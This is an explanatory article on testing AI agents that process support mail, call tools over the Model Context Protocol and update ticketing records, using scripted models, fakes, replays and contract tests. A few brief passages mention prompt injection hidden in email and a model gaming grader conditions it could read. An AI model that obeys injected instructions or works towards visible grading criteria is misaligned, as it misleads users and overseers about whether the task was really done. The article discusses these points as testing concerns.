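# Testing AI agents that read inboxes, call tools and update ticketing systems

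## How an agent reads, decides and acts on outside systems

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent combines a language model with an ordinary computer program that lets it act, which engineers call the harness (or sometimes the "scaffold"). The harness gathers the model's input, reads its output, and carries out the actions it requests. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness's work into six duties: presenting observations from outside, choosing what enters the model's input, running the loop, executing actions, storing state, and checking or restraining all of this.

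Some agents only draft text or code for a person to review. Others change records in a database, such as when they change hotel bookings, update insurance claims or give employees access to software.

A company that sells kitchen equipment online, for example, might use an agent to read its support inbox and keep its ticketing system up to date. (A ticketing system is a database with one record, or ticket, for each customer problem.) The agent has three tools, which are functions that the model can ask the harness to run: "search tickets", "create ticket" and "send reply". Billing staff make the refunds, though a company willing to take more risk could give the agent a fourth tool for that.

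### One message, six handovers

A customer writes that the company charged her card twice for order 1182. Information then passes from one part to another at six points.

1. Inbox to harness. The harness asks the mail service for new messages and fetches this one: sender, subject, body, date, and the identifier that the mail service assigned to it. The harness looks for that identifier in its list of processed messages, does not find it, and goes on.
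2. Harness to model. The harness builds the model's input from the company's standing instructions (open a ticket for every billing complaint unless one is open already), the descriptions of the three tools, and the customer's message. The model receives nothing else.
3. Model to harness. The model produces a structured request: the name of a tool, "search tickets", and its arguments, here the customer's address and the words "charged twice". Nothing has happened yet in the ticketing system.
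4. Harness to tool. The harness checks the request and runs it against the ticketing system.
5. Tool result back to model. The search finds no ticket. The harness appends the request and the result to the earlier input and sends everything to the model again.
6. Harness to its own records. When the model stops requesting tools, the harness adds the message's identifier to its list of processed messages and stores a log of the run.

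Handovers 3, 4 and 5 repeat for each tool request the model generates. After the empty search, it generates a "create ticket" request, and the ticketing system stores ticket 5073 and returns the number. Then it generates a "send reply" request with a text that quotes the number. The fourth call to the model produces a plain sentence with no tool request, such as "I opened ticket 5073 and wrote to the customer". The harness treats that as the end of the run.

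This cycle is called the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Bolin notes that the agent's closing sentence marks the end of the loop, but the real product is often whatever the tool calls changed along the way, which for Codex is edited code. The same applies to the inbox agent, whose product is a ticket and a sent email.

Codex also resends the whole history with each call, so the input grows during the run. Models accept only a limited amount of text at once, so when the input passes a set threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. An inbox agent built the same way could lose a ticket number when it shortens a long correspondence, without reporting an error.

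The model acts on the ticketing system only through other software. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the process for developers who use Claude models. The model requests an action, the developer's program runs it, and the result goes back into the conversation. This repeats as long as the model keeps stopping to use a tool. The model can also stop because it has reached its output limit or refuses to continue, so a harness that treats every stop as a success will record unfinished runs as complete. Guo and colleagues likewise distinguish a proposed action from an executed one. A model's request for a ticket has to pass through code, a network and another company's service before the ticket exists.

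By the end, two sets of records have changed. The backend state, stored in the outside systems, consists of tickets, sent mail and card charges. The harness state, stored in the harness, is the list of processed messages. The model sees only the parts of these records that the harness passes to it at handovers 2 and 5, and it never sees most of them.

### Tools and the Model Context Protocol

Every ticketing system and mail service has its own programming interface, so connecting each one to each agent by hand takes a lot of custom code. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered an open standard to replace these one-off connections. Under the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a program called a server offers tools, and a client inside the harness lists and calls them. MCP has spread widely. The project's announcement of its July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026),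 reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that matters most here, defines a tool by a name, a description in plain language and an input schema, which is a formal list of the fields that the tool accepts. The harness copies these into the model's input at handover 2. The description therefore affects what the model chooses, and an edit to one sentence of it can change the agent's behaviour while the code stays the same. At handover 4 the harness would send the ticketing server a request like this one (minus some metadata that the protocol requires):

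```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_ticket",
    "arguments": {
      "customer": "C-208",
      "subject": "Charged twice for order 1182"
    }
  }
}
```

A failed tool call returns one of two kinds of error. A protocol error means that the server could not use the request, for instance because no tool has the requested name. A tool execution error is an ordinary result with an error flag, and covers problems such as a wrongly formatted date or a fault in the service behind the tool. Under the specification, clients should pass execution errors to the model, which can often correct the argument and try again.

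Since July 2026 the protocol has kept no session between calls, so any copy of the server can answer any request. If a server needs to connect calls, for example to fill a shopping basket, it returns an identifier that the model must copy accurately into later calls. The maintainers found that this works better than hidden session state because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another.

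The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. If an inbox agent answers mail overnight and the company has no night shift, nobody is there to refuse, so the company relies heavily on having tested the agent beforehand.

### The vocabulary of a test

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from January 2026, defines a task as one test case with defined inputs and success criteria. For the double charge, the inputs are the customer's message and the starting records, which are a mailbox with one unread complaint and a ticketing system with many tickets but none open for this customer. The criteria might require exactly one new ticket, on her account, and one reply that quotes its number.

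One attempt at the task is a trial. The transcript is the full record of a trial, with every message, tool call and tool result in it. The outcome is the state of the outside records when the trial ends. A grader is the logic that scores some aspect of the trial, and it may contain several checks, such as "the ticket belongs to customer C-208". (Anthropic also uses the term "evaluation harness", for the program that runs tasks and collects scores. That is a different thing from the harness around the model.)

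Anthropic illustrates the difference between transcript and outcome with an agent that books flights. The agent's last message may read "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A grader that reads only the message would pass an agent that sent it without booking the flight.

### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over unchanged

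A conventional test runs a program on a fixed input and compares the result with the one the programmer expects. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes how agents disrupt this process, starting with the fact that the same input can give different outputs.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally uses those probabilities to draw one at random. Even if developers turn off the random draw so that the software always picks the most likely token, the output can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round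 as they add, so the order can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one is picked, and every later token depends on that choice.

The remedy is arithmetic that does not depend on batch size, and only whoever runs the model server can apply it. A company that rents its model by the call cannot, so its agent might search for old tickets at nine o'clock but, given the same message at ten, open a new one straight away. Huo and colleagues note that when a test fails once, a developer may be unable to tell a real defect from an accident of sampling.

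A trial of the inbox agent leaves a ticket behind, whereas most small software tests leave no records. If a tester sends the same complaint again without deleting ticket 5073, the agent's search will find that ticket, and the correct action will no longer be to open a new one.

Errors also persist within a run. Suppose the search returns a ticket from another customer with the same surname, and the model mistakes that customer for the one who wrote. The agent then opens the new ticket on the wrong account and quotes that ticket in its reply. Each call is valid, and the mistake happens two steps before anything a customer would notice.

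An agent can also complete a task correctly in many ways. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, about a test environment for business agents, gives the example of a test that requires four tool calls in a fixed order: fetch the booking, fetch the customer's profile, change the booking, update the ticket. An agent that looks at the ticket first, or skips a profile it does not need, fails that test even if it does the job properly. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a booking task. It failed the test as written but got the customer a better result than the test's designers had thought of.

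This is a good reason to grade an agent by the final records, but the steps it takes sometimes matter too. A refund agent that pays first and verifies the customer's identity afterwards can leave perfect records. Huo and colleagues base their whole approach on the transcript because many failures are visible only there.

### Does the code work, does the model choose well, are the records right?

People who ask whether an agent "works" tend to treat these three questions as one, but they need separate answers once something goes wrong. Suppose the customer with the double charge ends up without a ticket on her account.

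A model can request "create ticket" and "send reply" in a single response. If the harness runs only the second, that is a bug in ordinary code, and a better model will not remove it. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured how well developers test the harness in ten widely used open-source agents. They focused on harness code whose data or control flow depends on the model's output, such as the lines that look up the requested tool and unpack its arguments. The projects' own tests ran 44% of those lines on average, ranging from 5% in RD-Agent to 93% in Kimi Code. A test can run a line and still miss a fault in it, so these figures, if anything, overstate how well the code is tested. Benchmarks do little to fill the gap because most of them score the agent as a black box.

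The harness may also have worked correctly while the model mistook a closed ticket from last March, about a different double charge, for a match and so did not request a new one. The fault is then in the model's choice, which a tester can examine without a ticketing system by giving the model the same input and search result and looking at what it requests. Many tool-use benchmarks do roughly this, scoring whether the model picks a suitable tool and fills in the arguments correctly.

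The record can be wrong even when both parts pass their own tests. The harness might put the customer's email address in a field where the ticketing system expects an account number, and the system might store a ticket that belongs to nobody. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind ThinkingBox, lists further ways this can happen: the right call on the wrong customer, an update before the customer has confirmed it, or an acceptable message with no change to the database. Microsoft illustrates the last of these with a travel agent that confirms a request for a quiet room but leaves the booking's special-requests field empty, which the guest discovers at check-in.

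Li and colleagues ran 18 models through 507 business tasks of this sort, 20 times each, and graded them mainly on the records they left behind. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 66.5% of its trials. Many failed trials ended without an error after valid calls that changed something, so a developer who watched only for error messages would have missed these failures.

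## Dividing the agent into parts that can be tested separately

To find out whether the model or the code around it (the harness) caused a failure, a tester has to run one without the other. The two are fairly easy to separate because they only exchange messages. The tester can replace the model with a small program that returns prepared responses in the model's format, and the harness will process them as usual. The tester can also replace the ticketing system with a table in memory, and the model's input will stay the same as long as the search results look the same.

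### Four places to cut

The inbox agent has four parts that a tester can run separately. Some checks on these parts give the same result every time, but others vary from run to run, so their results are only meaningful as a rate over repeated trials.

| Part | What it does in the inbox agent | Exact checks | Checks over repeated trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code before the model call | Fetches mail, skips processed messages, builds the model's input | The input contains the full complaint, the current instructions and the three tool descriptions | None needed |
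| Model call | Produces a tool request or a closing sentence | Whether one particular response is well formed | How often the model searches before it opens a ticket |
| Code that handles the model's output | Finds the requested tool, unpacks the arguments, decides whether to continue | A given response leads to a given call, error message or stop | None needed |
| Code that writes outward | Creates the ticket and sends the reply | On a test database, the new ticket has the right account and subject | How often the live service is slow or unavailable |

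The code that runs before the model call can pass every exact check and still produce a poor prompt. A test of that code can confirm that the prompt contains the rule about opening a ticket "unless one is open already", but measuring how often the model follows the rule requires running the model.

In July 2026, the software company Red Hat described a typical test of the model's choices. The test sends the same query eight times, counts the runs in which the agent picked the right tools, and compares the result with a threshold such as 85%. At that threshold, the agent needs at least seven correct runs to pass, since six is only 75%. An agent that picks the right tools in exactly 85% of runs on average will get seven or eight right only about 66% of the time, so a nightly test would fail by chance about one night in three, even if nothing had changed. Red Hat suggests starting with thresholds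 5–10% below the real target.

The code that handles the model's output is ordinary code, but its input can be almost anything a language model might write, so the hard part of testing it is deciding which responses to try.

### Stubs, mocks and fakes

A "test double" is anything that stands in for a real component during a test. A stub gives fixed answers, so a stub for "search tickets" might return an empty list whatever the query. A mock also checks how the code called it, so a mock for "create ticket" could fail the test unless the harness calls it exactly once, for customer C-208. A fake is a simplified working version, such as a ticketing system that keeps its tickets in memory.

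The choice between a fake and a stub affects what an agent does. Suppose the model opens a ticket and then searches again to confirm that it exists. A fake returns the new ticket, but a stub returns the same empty list as before, so the model may well open a second ticket and the tester would see a failure that the stub caused.

In practice people use these words loosely. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) defines mocks strictly, as objects "pre-programmed with expectations" about the calls they will receive, but then uses the word for a stand-in model that mainly returns prepared answers, which is closer to a stub. LangChain, a popular library for building agents, has a "fake model" that returns prepared answers and also records every call, so a test can inspect exactly what the harness sent to the model.

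### A scripted model with real tools

Phoenix's *Mock the LLM, Keep the Tools Real* describes testing an agent that makes slideshows. A full run needed four or five model generations, took ninety seconds and cost money. Replacing the model, the tools and the file system with test doubles would have made the test fast, but the test would still have passed if the slide-rendering code broke. Phoenix therefore replaced only the model's decisions, using a prewritten list of tool calls and their arguments, which the real tools execute. The test runs in tens of milliseconds.

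In a test of this kind for the inbox agent, the search tool could take an email address and return the account number for that address and any matching tickets.

```python
def test_double_charge_opens_one_ticket():
    db = TestDatabase(accounts={"ana@example.com": "C-208"},
                      next_ticket=5073)
    mail = FakeMail()
    model = ScriptedModel([
        call("search_tickets", address="ana@example.com",
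             text="charged twice"),
        call("create_ticket", customer="C-208",
             subject="Charged twice for order 1182"),
        call("send_reply", to="ana@example.com",
             text="Your ticket number is 5073."),
        say("I opened ticket 5073 and wrote to the customer."),
    ])

    run_harness(model, real_tools(db, mail), message=COMPLAINT)

    assert db.open_tickets("C-208") == [5073]
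    assert "5073" in mail.only_message().text
    assert model.times_called == 4
```

Apart from the mail service, all the code between the script and the database is the code that runs in production. The test fails if the harness skips a request or unpacks the arguments wrongly, or if the ticketing tool writes the account number to the wrong column.

The last line of the test matters because scripted models behave differently when they run out of responses. LangChain warns that its Python version cannot restart once it reaches the end of its script, so tests that share one script start to fail partway through. The scripted model from Temporal, which makes software for long-running processes, goes back to the beginning. If a harness mistakenly calls that model a fifth time, it receives the search request again, and the test may never report an error.

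Some tools are too slow or expensive to run in every test, and some have unwanted effects, like sending email. Phoenix lets each step in the script include a prepared result. The harness then skips the real tool but still checks the result against the tool's output schema, so a result with a missing field fails at once. The slow tool keeps its own test.

A scripted model can also quickly produce responses that real models rarely give. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a good source of examples. It collects 255 bugs from four open-source projects (the coding agents Codex and Gemini-CLI, and the agent libraries LangChain and CrewAI) that appear only when the model responds in a particular way and the harness mishandles the response. In 62 of them, the model gave a tool argument that the harness did not expect. In 49 the response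 was not in the format the harness was trying to read, in 12 it was empty, and in 11 the model used a tool or argument name that did not exist. In one CrewAI case, the model left out the name of the coworker to ask, the harness filled the gap with Python's empty value, and the user got a raw programming error. A tester can script any of these responses in one line, but might need hundreds of runs with a live model to see one.

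A passing test does not show whether a real model would make these requests. The script also moves to its next line whatever the tools return, so it would still open the ticket on C-208 if the search returned the wrong account.

### A real model with fake tools

The opposite arrangement keeps the model and replaces the systems around it. In this test, the customer writes again about the double charge while her first ticket is still open, so the agent should reply without opening another.

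```python
def test_second_complaint_opens_no_new_ticket():
    passed = 0
    for trial in range(8):
        tickets = FakeTicketing(accounts={"ana@example.com": "C-208"},
                                open_tickets=[TICKET_5073])
        mail = FakeMail()
        run_harness(LIVE_MODEL, [*tickets.tools(), *mail.tools()],
                    message=SECOND_COMPLAINT)
        if tickets.created == [] and len(mail.sent) == 1:
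            passed += 1
    assert passed >= 7
```

This test can expose an ambiguous instruction, a misleading tool description or a new model version that behaves differently. In Red Hat's example, an update passes all its unit tests, but the agent then starts running a web search every time somebody says "Hello". Fake tools also make it safe to test dangerous choices. If the model tries to pay out $4,000, a fake refund tool can record the attempt without moving any money.

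The fake has to present the same name, description and input schema as the real tool because the model reads all three. Huo and colleagues argue that test doubles for agents should reproduce how tool descriptions affect the model as well as how the tools behave. Loading the descriptions from the real server helps, because a description the tester writes from memory may be clearer than the one customers' agents use, in which case the model will do better in the test than in production.

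This arrangement misses any difference between the fake and the real service. tianpan.co's *The Integration Test Mirage* (2026) describes an export job that returned 200 records to a user who had 14,000. The real service split its results into pages of 200, and the agent read only the first page. In the tests, the fake returned its 200 records all at once, so the agent never needed to request a second page.

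Kohl and colleagues at BMW and Amazon Web Services combine the two arrangements in a single test. In their example, a driver asks an assistance agent for help. A script supplies the model's first responses, which ask permission to diagnose the car, request the vehicle and customer data, and report that everything is fine. The driver then asks for winter tires next Monday, and the live model takes over. The test checks that the agent listed the available appointments and booked one with the right reason. The script saves the tester from rerunning the test until a live model happens to bring the conversation to that point.

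They check tool calls here and ignore the wording of the agent's answer, so the same check works when the driver writes in German or Chinese. Their evidence for the whole approach is qualitative. They report that it made failures easier to trace and tests quicker to run, but they did not compare teams that used it with teams that did not.

### The objection that scripted tests miss the agent

Red Hat objects that unit tests with a mocked model "test your scaffolding, not your agent", because a script replaces the decisions that make it an agent. Software teams traditionally aim for about 70% unit tests (of one small piece of code), 20% integration tests (of several pieces working together) and 10% tests of the whole system. In *The Agent Test Pyramid*, Pan (2026) argues that this mix assumes units are cheap, isolated and deterministic, while a "unit" in an agent is a model call that costs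 money and gives a different answer each time.

Pan is right about tests of the model's choices. But the function that looks up a requested tool is also a unit, and with a scripted model it costs no more to test than any other function and is just as deterministic. Phoenix acknowledges that a passing test of this kind shows only that "the scaffolding behaves when the agent behaves", and measures the live model separately. Red Hat agrees that tests with a mocked model catch real bugs in retry logic, parsing and prompt assembly, and recommends running them on every code change and the live tests every night. Both sides would therefore run both kinds of test. They differ mainly on which failures worry them more, and that depends partly on how many bugs the scaffolding contains.

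### Bugs in the code that handles model output

There are quite a few, judging by the study of ten open-source agents by Xiong and colleagues, from October 2026. They concentrate on what they call LLM-dependent harness code and define it formally. For an agent *A*, let *H(A)* be the statements in its harness and *S(A)* the statements that call a language model. Then

LDH(*A*) = { *h* in *H(A)* : some *s* in *S(A)* exists with *s* → *h* }

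where *s* → *h* means that *h* depends on *s*, either directly or through a chain of other statements. The dependence can be on data or on control. In the inbox agent, the line that unpacks the arguments of "create ticket" depends on data from the model. The line that adds the message's identifier to the list of processed messages uses no data from the model, but it only runs when the model stops requesting tools, so it depends on the model for control. The line that fetches new mail depends on neither and falls outside the set.

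On average, this code made up 22% of the lines in the ten agents but 32% of the branches, which are the alternative paths at each decision in a program. The developers' tests reached 44.27% of its lines and 41.18% of its branches.

Xiong and colleagues also used mutation testing to see how many faults the tests would catch. A program makes a small change to the code, called a mutant, and runs the tests again. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. Suppose a refund agent's harness sends any request above $100 to a person for approval, and the mutant changes "above $100" to "$100 or above". Unless a test tries a refund of exactly $100, every test still passes and the mutant survives. The mutation score, which is the share of mutants that the tests kill, averaged 33.60% for LLM-dependent harness code. About 38% of the mutants were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that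 the tests did run, but no test failed.

A closer look at 700 decision points in this code found that tests tried every outcome at 26% of them, some outcomes at 25%, and none at 50%. Decisions about tool requests were tested most thoroughly, probably because a tool's schema defines a valid request. Decisions that coordinate the agent's work, such as when to continue or hand over a task, were tested least thoroughly, with every outcome tried at only 14%. A test often has to reproduce a history of earlier steps to reach one of these coordination decisions.

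Kimi Code, the coding agent with the highest line coverage of the ten, also had the highest mutation score, at 71%. Its developers had built reusable test helpers: functions that produce a valid model response of a given kind, scripted models that follow a realistic sequence of messages, and small local servers that imitate the model provider. The developers of OpenClaw, a much larger general-purpose agent, also used many test doubles but built them separately for each test, and its mutation score was 53%. The scores could differ for many reasons, so this comparison alone does not prove that the helpers raised Kimi Code's score.

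Stronger evidence comes from HarnessTester, a program that Xiong and colleagues built to write such tests automatically. It finds LLM-dependent lines that no test runs and has a language model write tests to reach them. The prompt instructs the model to follow the rules for exchanging data between the harness's components, such as which fields a tool request must have and what must happen before a function runs. If a test uses an object defined elsewhere in the code, the model can request the definition instead of guessing its fields.

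HarnessTester found 43 of 250 old bugs that developers had since fixed. A version without support for these rules found 15, and the best general-purpose test generator found 2. Supporting the rules made a large difference, but the full version still missed about five in six bugs, even though it was told which functions contained them. It also raised seven false alarms, typically because a test broke the rules. One test left out a required field and then expected a fallback that the code had never offered.

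HarnessTester found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown. Developers confirmed 69 of the 88. Another 11 were in Roo Code and could not be reported because its maintainers had archived the project. The model calls for the whole search cost about $82. With this many bugs found, it is hard to dismiss scripted tests for exercising only scaffolding.

### Recording real responses and replaying them

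One way to get realistic test data is to record a real run. A recorder sits between the harness and the model's server and saves every request with its response. During a test, it looks up each request and returns the saved response without contacting the server. It can do the same for tool calls.

Many teams already collect most of what they need in traces. Kohl and colleagues use OpenTelemetry, a common open standard for logging what a program does. Each user message and the agent's answer to it form one trace. Within the trace, a "span" describes each operation, such as a model or tool call, with its start time, end time and details. An identifier links all the traces of one conversation. If the spans contain full requests and responses, a developer who receives a customer's complaint can use the inputs from the trace to write a test that fails in the same way, then fix the agent until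 the test passes. Spans that contain only names and timings can't be used to replay a run. Huo and colleagues add that current test frameworks offer little support for replaying runs, so developers tend to look at traces when something breaks but seldom turn them into permanent tests.

Recordings of a support inbox also contain customers' names and addresses, and sometimes passwords. Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, removes secrets before it saves its history to disk, but HarnessTester found that it missed any secret stored in a list inside another list and saved it in plain text.

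Replaying recorded model responses against real tools gives the same kind of test as a scripted model, but with the odd phrasing and formatting of real output. Replaying recorded tool results to a live model is more fragile, because it works only as long as the model makes the same requests as in the recording. If the model searches for "double charge" and the recording has "charged twice", there is no saved result to return.

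Recordings also go out of date. After someone edits the prompt, the harness sends a request that doesn't match the recording. A strict recorder reports an error, even if the new prompt works well. A lenient one returns the saved responses in order, so the test passes whatever effect the edit has on the model.

A new model version is harder to notice because the harness's requests may hardly change, so the test keeps replaying the old model's choices. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, point out that the same prompts and tools can behave differently on different versions of one model. They give the hypothetical example of a home assistant that turns on the lights when somebody says it is too dark to read. After the provider updates the model without an announcement, the assistant sometimes asks whether it should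 turn them on.

A change to a tool's schema can make a test that uses recordings fail when the agent works, or pass when it is broken. Suppose the ticketing system renames the field "customer" to "account_id". If the test replays the model's recorded output but runs the real tool, the old request fails, although a live model that reads the new schema would probably use the new name. If the test also replays the tool's recorded response, it passes, even if the harness still has the old name somewhere and every real request would fail.

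Teams can save the model version, the prompt and the tool schemas with each recording, and make the test fail with a clear message when any of them changes. Someone then has to make a new recording and compare it with the old one. The expected answers in live tests also need upkeep. Red Hat advises reviewing them whenever tools, prompts or models change, and holding off on such tests while an agent gets new tools every week.

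### Checking a fake against the real service

Fakes also go out of date, and they can be wrong from the start. The usual remedy is a contract test, which runs the same checks against the fake and a test account on the real service.

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("service", [FakeTicketing(), TicketingTestAccount()])
def test_search_returns_every_match(service):
    for n in range(201):
        service.create_ticket(customer="C-208", subject=f"Test {n}")
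    assert len(service.search_tickets(customer="C-208")) == 201
```

If the real service returns at most 200 tickets per page, the fake passes this test and the real service fails. The tester learns that the fake returns too many tickets at once and gives it the same limit. Tests with the live model will then show whether the agent requests the second page. Page limits, error messages, default values and the order of results are worth checking this way, since an agent may depend on any of them.

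Tests against the real service are slower and need credentials, so LangChain recommends keeping tests that make real network calls separate from fast unit tests. A team could run the contract tests every night and the tests that use the fake on every code change.

Checking a test double against the tool's schema, as Phoenix does, is a weaker safeguard. It catches a result with a missing field but not an incomplete list of tickets, which still fits the schema.

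Coding agents now write many test doubles, and it is easy to accept a double because the test runs. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) examines mocks and stubs that language models and coding agents generate. It considers separately whether the test runs, whether the double behaves like the one a developer wrote, and whether the test can still detect incorrect calls between components. A test can run and pass even if the double behaves differently from the developer's and the test can't detect incorrect calls.

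### What developers test in practice

Hasan and colleagues studied the unit tests of 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications. More than 70% of the testing effort went into deterministic parts such as tools and workflows. Less than 5% went into the part where the model plans what to do, and about 1% of tests involved prompts.

The low figure for planning is less worrying than it looks because unit tests are a poor way to measure a model, and some teams use other methods. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, September 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agents and found that about half (78) had some form of evaluation, benchmark or adversarial exercise. The 1% for prompts is harder to excuse, because the code that assembles a prompt is deterministic and checking that it includes the right instructions takes almost no effort.

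Of the same 157 projects, 137 had conventional tests and 95 had tests related to security or safety. Only eight had tests for prompt injection (instructions that someone hides in text the model will read, such as an email) or similar attacks. This is a serious gap for an agent that reads mail from strangers. Tests of behaviour over several tool calls were also much less systematic than tests of single functions. Dai and colleagues checked whether such tests existed, not how well they worked, so actual protection may be lower than these counts suggest.

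Huo and colleagues cite similar results from *Tangent*, another 2026 study of open-source agent projects. Roughly 7–8% of the tests in those projects dealt with security, performance, recovery from failures and other requirements beyond basic function. Developers had no accepted standard for how much testing was enough and relied on their own judgement.

These numbers are compatible with those of Xiong and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Hasan and colleagues counted the tests in each part of the code and found that most testing effort goes into deterministic code. Xiong and colleagues measured how much of the code the tests run, and found that it was less than half of the code that handles the model's output, which is deterministic too. A project can have hundreds of tests that call its tools directly and none that starts from a model's response.

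### When every part passes and the ticket is still wrong

Suppose a team has done all of this for the inbox agent. The customer with the double charge has two accounts under one email address, C-208 for her household and C-311 for her café. Order 1182 belongs to C-208, but yesterday she ordered napkins for the café.

The search tool's tests confirm that it returns all accounts for an address, with the most recently used one first. To keep the model's input short, the harness passes on only the first account in each result. The harness's tests confirm this too, using sample data with one account per address. In eight out of eight trials, the model opens the ticket on the account it receives. The ticketing system correctly stores any valid ticket it receives.

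When the complaint arrives, the search returns C-311 and then C-208. The harness drops C-208. The model opens a ticket on C-311, and billing staff check the café's charges, find nothing wrong and close the ticket.

Neither arrangement would have caught this. The scripted model opens its ticket on C-208 regardless of the search result, and the live model works with a fake in which each address has one account. Even a contract test would pass unless the tester had thought to give an address two accounts. The mistake is that the harness relies on an address identifying a single account, which the search tool does not guarantee.

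To catch it, a test has to run the live model, the real harness and the real ticketing code together on data that includes a shared address, and then check that the ticket is on the account that placed order 1182. Test data modelled on the company's real customer records is more likely to include a shared address than data a programmer invents.

Chen and colleagues found comparable cases in real projects. In one, Gemini-CLI's model wrote a description of a code change with backticks around some words. The harness passed the description to the command line, where backticks mark a command to run, and those words disappeared from it. The model's text was valid, and the command line worked as documented.

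Chen and colleagues read 3,037 issues and found that 255 of them (8.4%) were bugs that depended on both the model's response and the harness's handling of it. In 108 of those 255, the agent appeared to work normally but produced a wrong result with no error message. The true share may be higher, because the sample contains only problems that somebody noticed, reported and discussed.

People also disagree about who should fix such bugs. In 66% of the 255 cases, users proposed a change to the harness or complained about it. Developers merged a harness fix in 24%, blamed the model in 15%, and joined the discussion without settling where the fix belonged in 46%. The café's ticket needs a harness fix, because no improvement in the model would help while the harness keeps removing C-208 from its input.

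## State the model never reads

The café's ticket went wrong because the harness had information about account C-208 that was missing from the model's input. When the inbox agent handles the double charge, the model reads a few hundred words of mail, instructions and search results, while the mail service, the ticketing system and the harness together hold many thousands of records. Most of those records are irrelevant to the task, and the model should never see some of them, such as passwords. But a few determine whether the agent's action is correct.

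### Harness, backend and evaluator

The inbox agent's harness stores a list of processed messages, its position in the inbox, a map from each mail thread to its ticket, and the passwords for the mail and ticketing services. The company's own code maintains this state, so its developers can test it as they would any other program.

Hidden backend state is the records and rules in outside systems that don't appear in any tool result. Suppose an administrator set up the ticketing system to hold a customer's unshipped orders whenever someone opens a billing ticket. "Create ticket" returns only the ticket's number. If the customer with the double charge has another order due to ship tomorrow, the agent delays it by opening the ticket, and its reply won't tell her. For a customer with no unshipped orders, the same call is harmless. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for business agents, concentrates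 on such cases, where the same final action is safe or unsafe depending on earlier steps in the workflow, so an auditor can't tell which it was from the action alone.

Evaluator state exists only in tests. It includes the conditions the grader will check and the event log it will check them against. A model that could read the conditions might work towards them instead of solving the customer's problem. *SecondChance* (2026) tests whether agents recover from errors. At each checkpoint, it saves the state of the environment, the history the agent has seen, and notes for the evaluator, such as what counts as a correction. The model never receives the notes, except in experiments that deliberately reveal part of them.

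### What a decision can depend on

Researchers describe an agent in this position with a partially observable Markov decision process. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, use one for a simulated company, and Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, add the history that the agent works from. The main parts are:

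- the state *s*ₜ, which is every record in the database at step *t*;
- the action *a*ₜ, which is a tool's name and its arguments;
- the transition *s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), which includes everything that automatic rules do in response to the action;
- the observation *o*ₜ₊₁ = Ω(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), which is what the tool returns.

The agent chooses its next action *a* with probability π(*a* | *h*ₜ), where *h*ₜ = (*o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ) is the history so far, and the instructions and tools stay fixed. The state *s*ₜ can affect this choice only through the parts of the observations that the harness passes to the model.

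Suppose two different states produce the same history *h*, but the correct action is *a* in one and *b* in the other. Any model chooses with the same probabilities in both states, and π(*a* | *h*) + π(*b* | *h*) cannot exceed 1. Its success rates in the two states therefore add up to at most 100%, and if the states are equally common, it will be right at most half the time. To do better, the model must first take another action whose result differs between the two states, such as asking the customer.

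A tester can look for such pairs without running a model. The test below sets up order 1182 on each of the customer's two accounts in turn and compares what the model would receive after its search.

```python
def test_model_can_tell_which_account_ordered():
    household = model_input_after_search(order_1182_on="C-208")
    cafe = model_input_after_search(order_1182_on="C-311")
    assert household != cafe
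```

With the original harness, both inputs contain only C-311, so the test fails. It still fails if the harness passes on both accounts, because both inputs then contain C-311 and C-208 but neither shows which account placed the order. The search result has to include order numbers, or the agent needs a tool that looks them up.

### Context objects

Agent frameworks let developers store data that their code needs but the model does not. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, the developer creates an object of any kind and passes it to the run. Every tool function can read and change the object, but it "is not sent to the LLM", according to OpenAI's *Context management*. In the example there, the object holds a user's name and number. The model calls the tool "fetch_user_age" without any arguments. The tool function takes the name from the object and returns "The user John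 is 47 years old", so the name reaches the model only through the tool's result.

To give the model information, a developer has to put it in the conversation history, through the instructions, the input, a tool result, or a document or web search.

AI SDK's *Runtime and Tool Context* describes a finer division in another library. The whole run shares one object, and each tool also has a private object with the credentials it needs. In the inbox agent, "send reply" would receive the mail password and "search tickets" would receive only the ticketing password.

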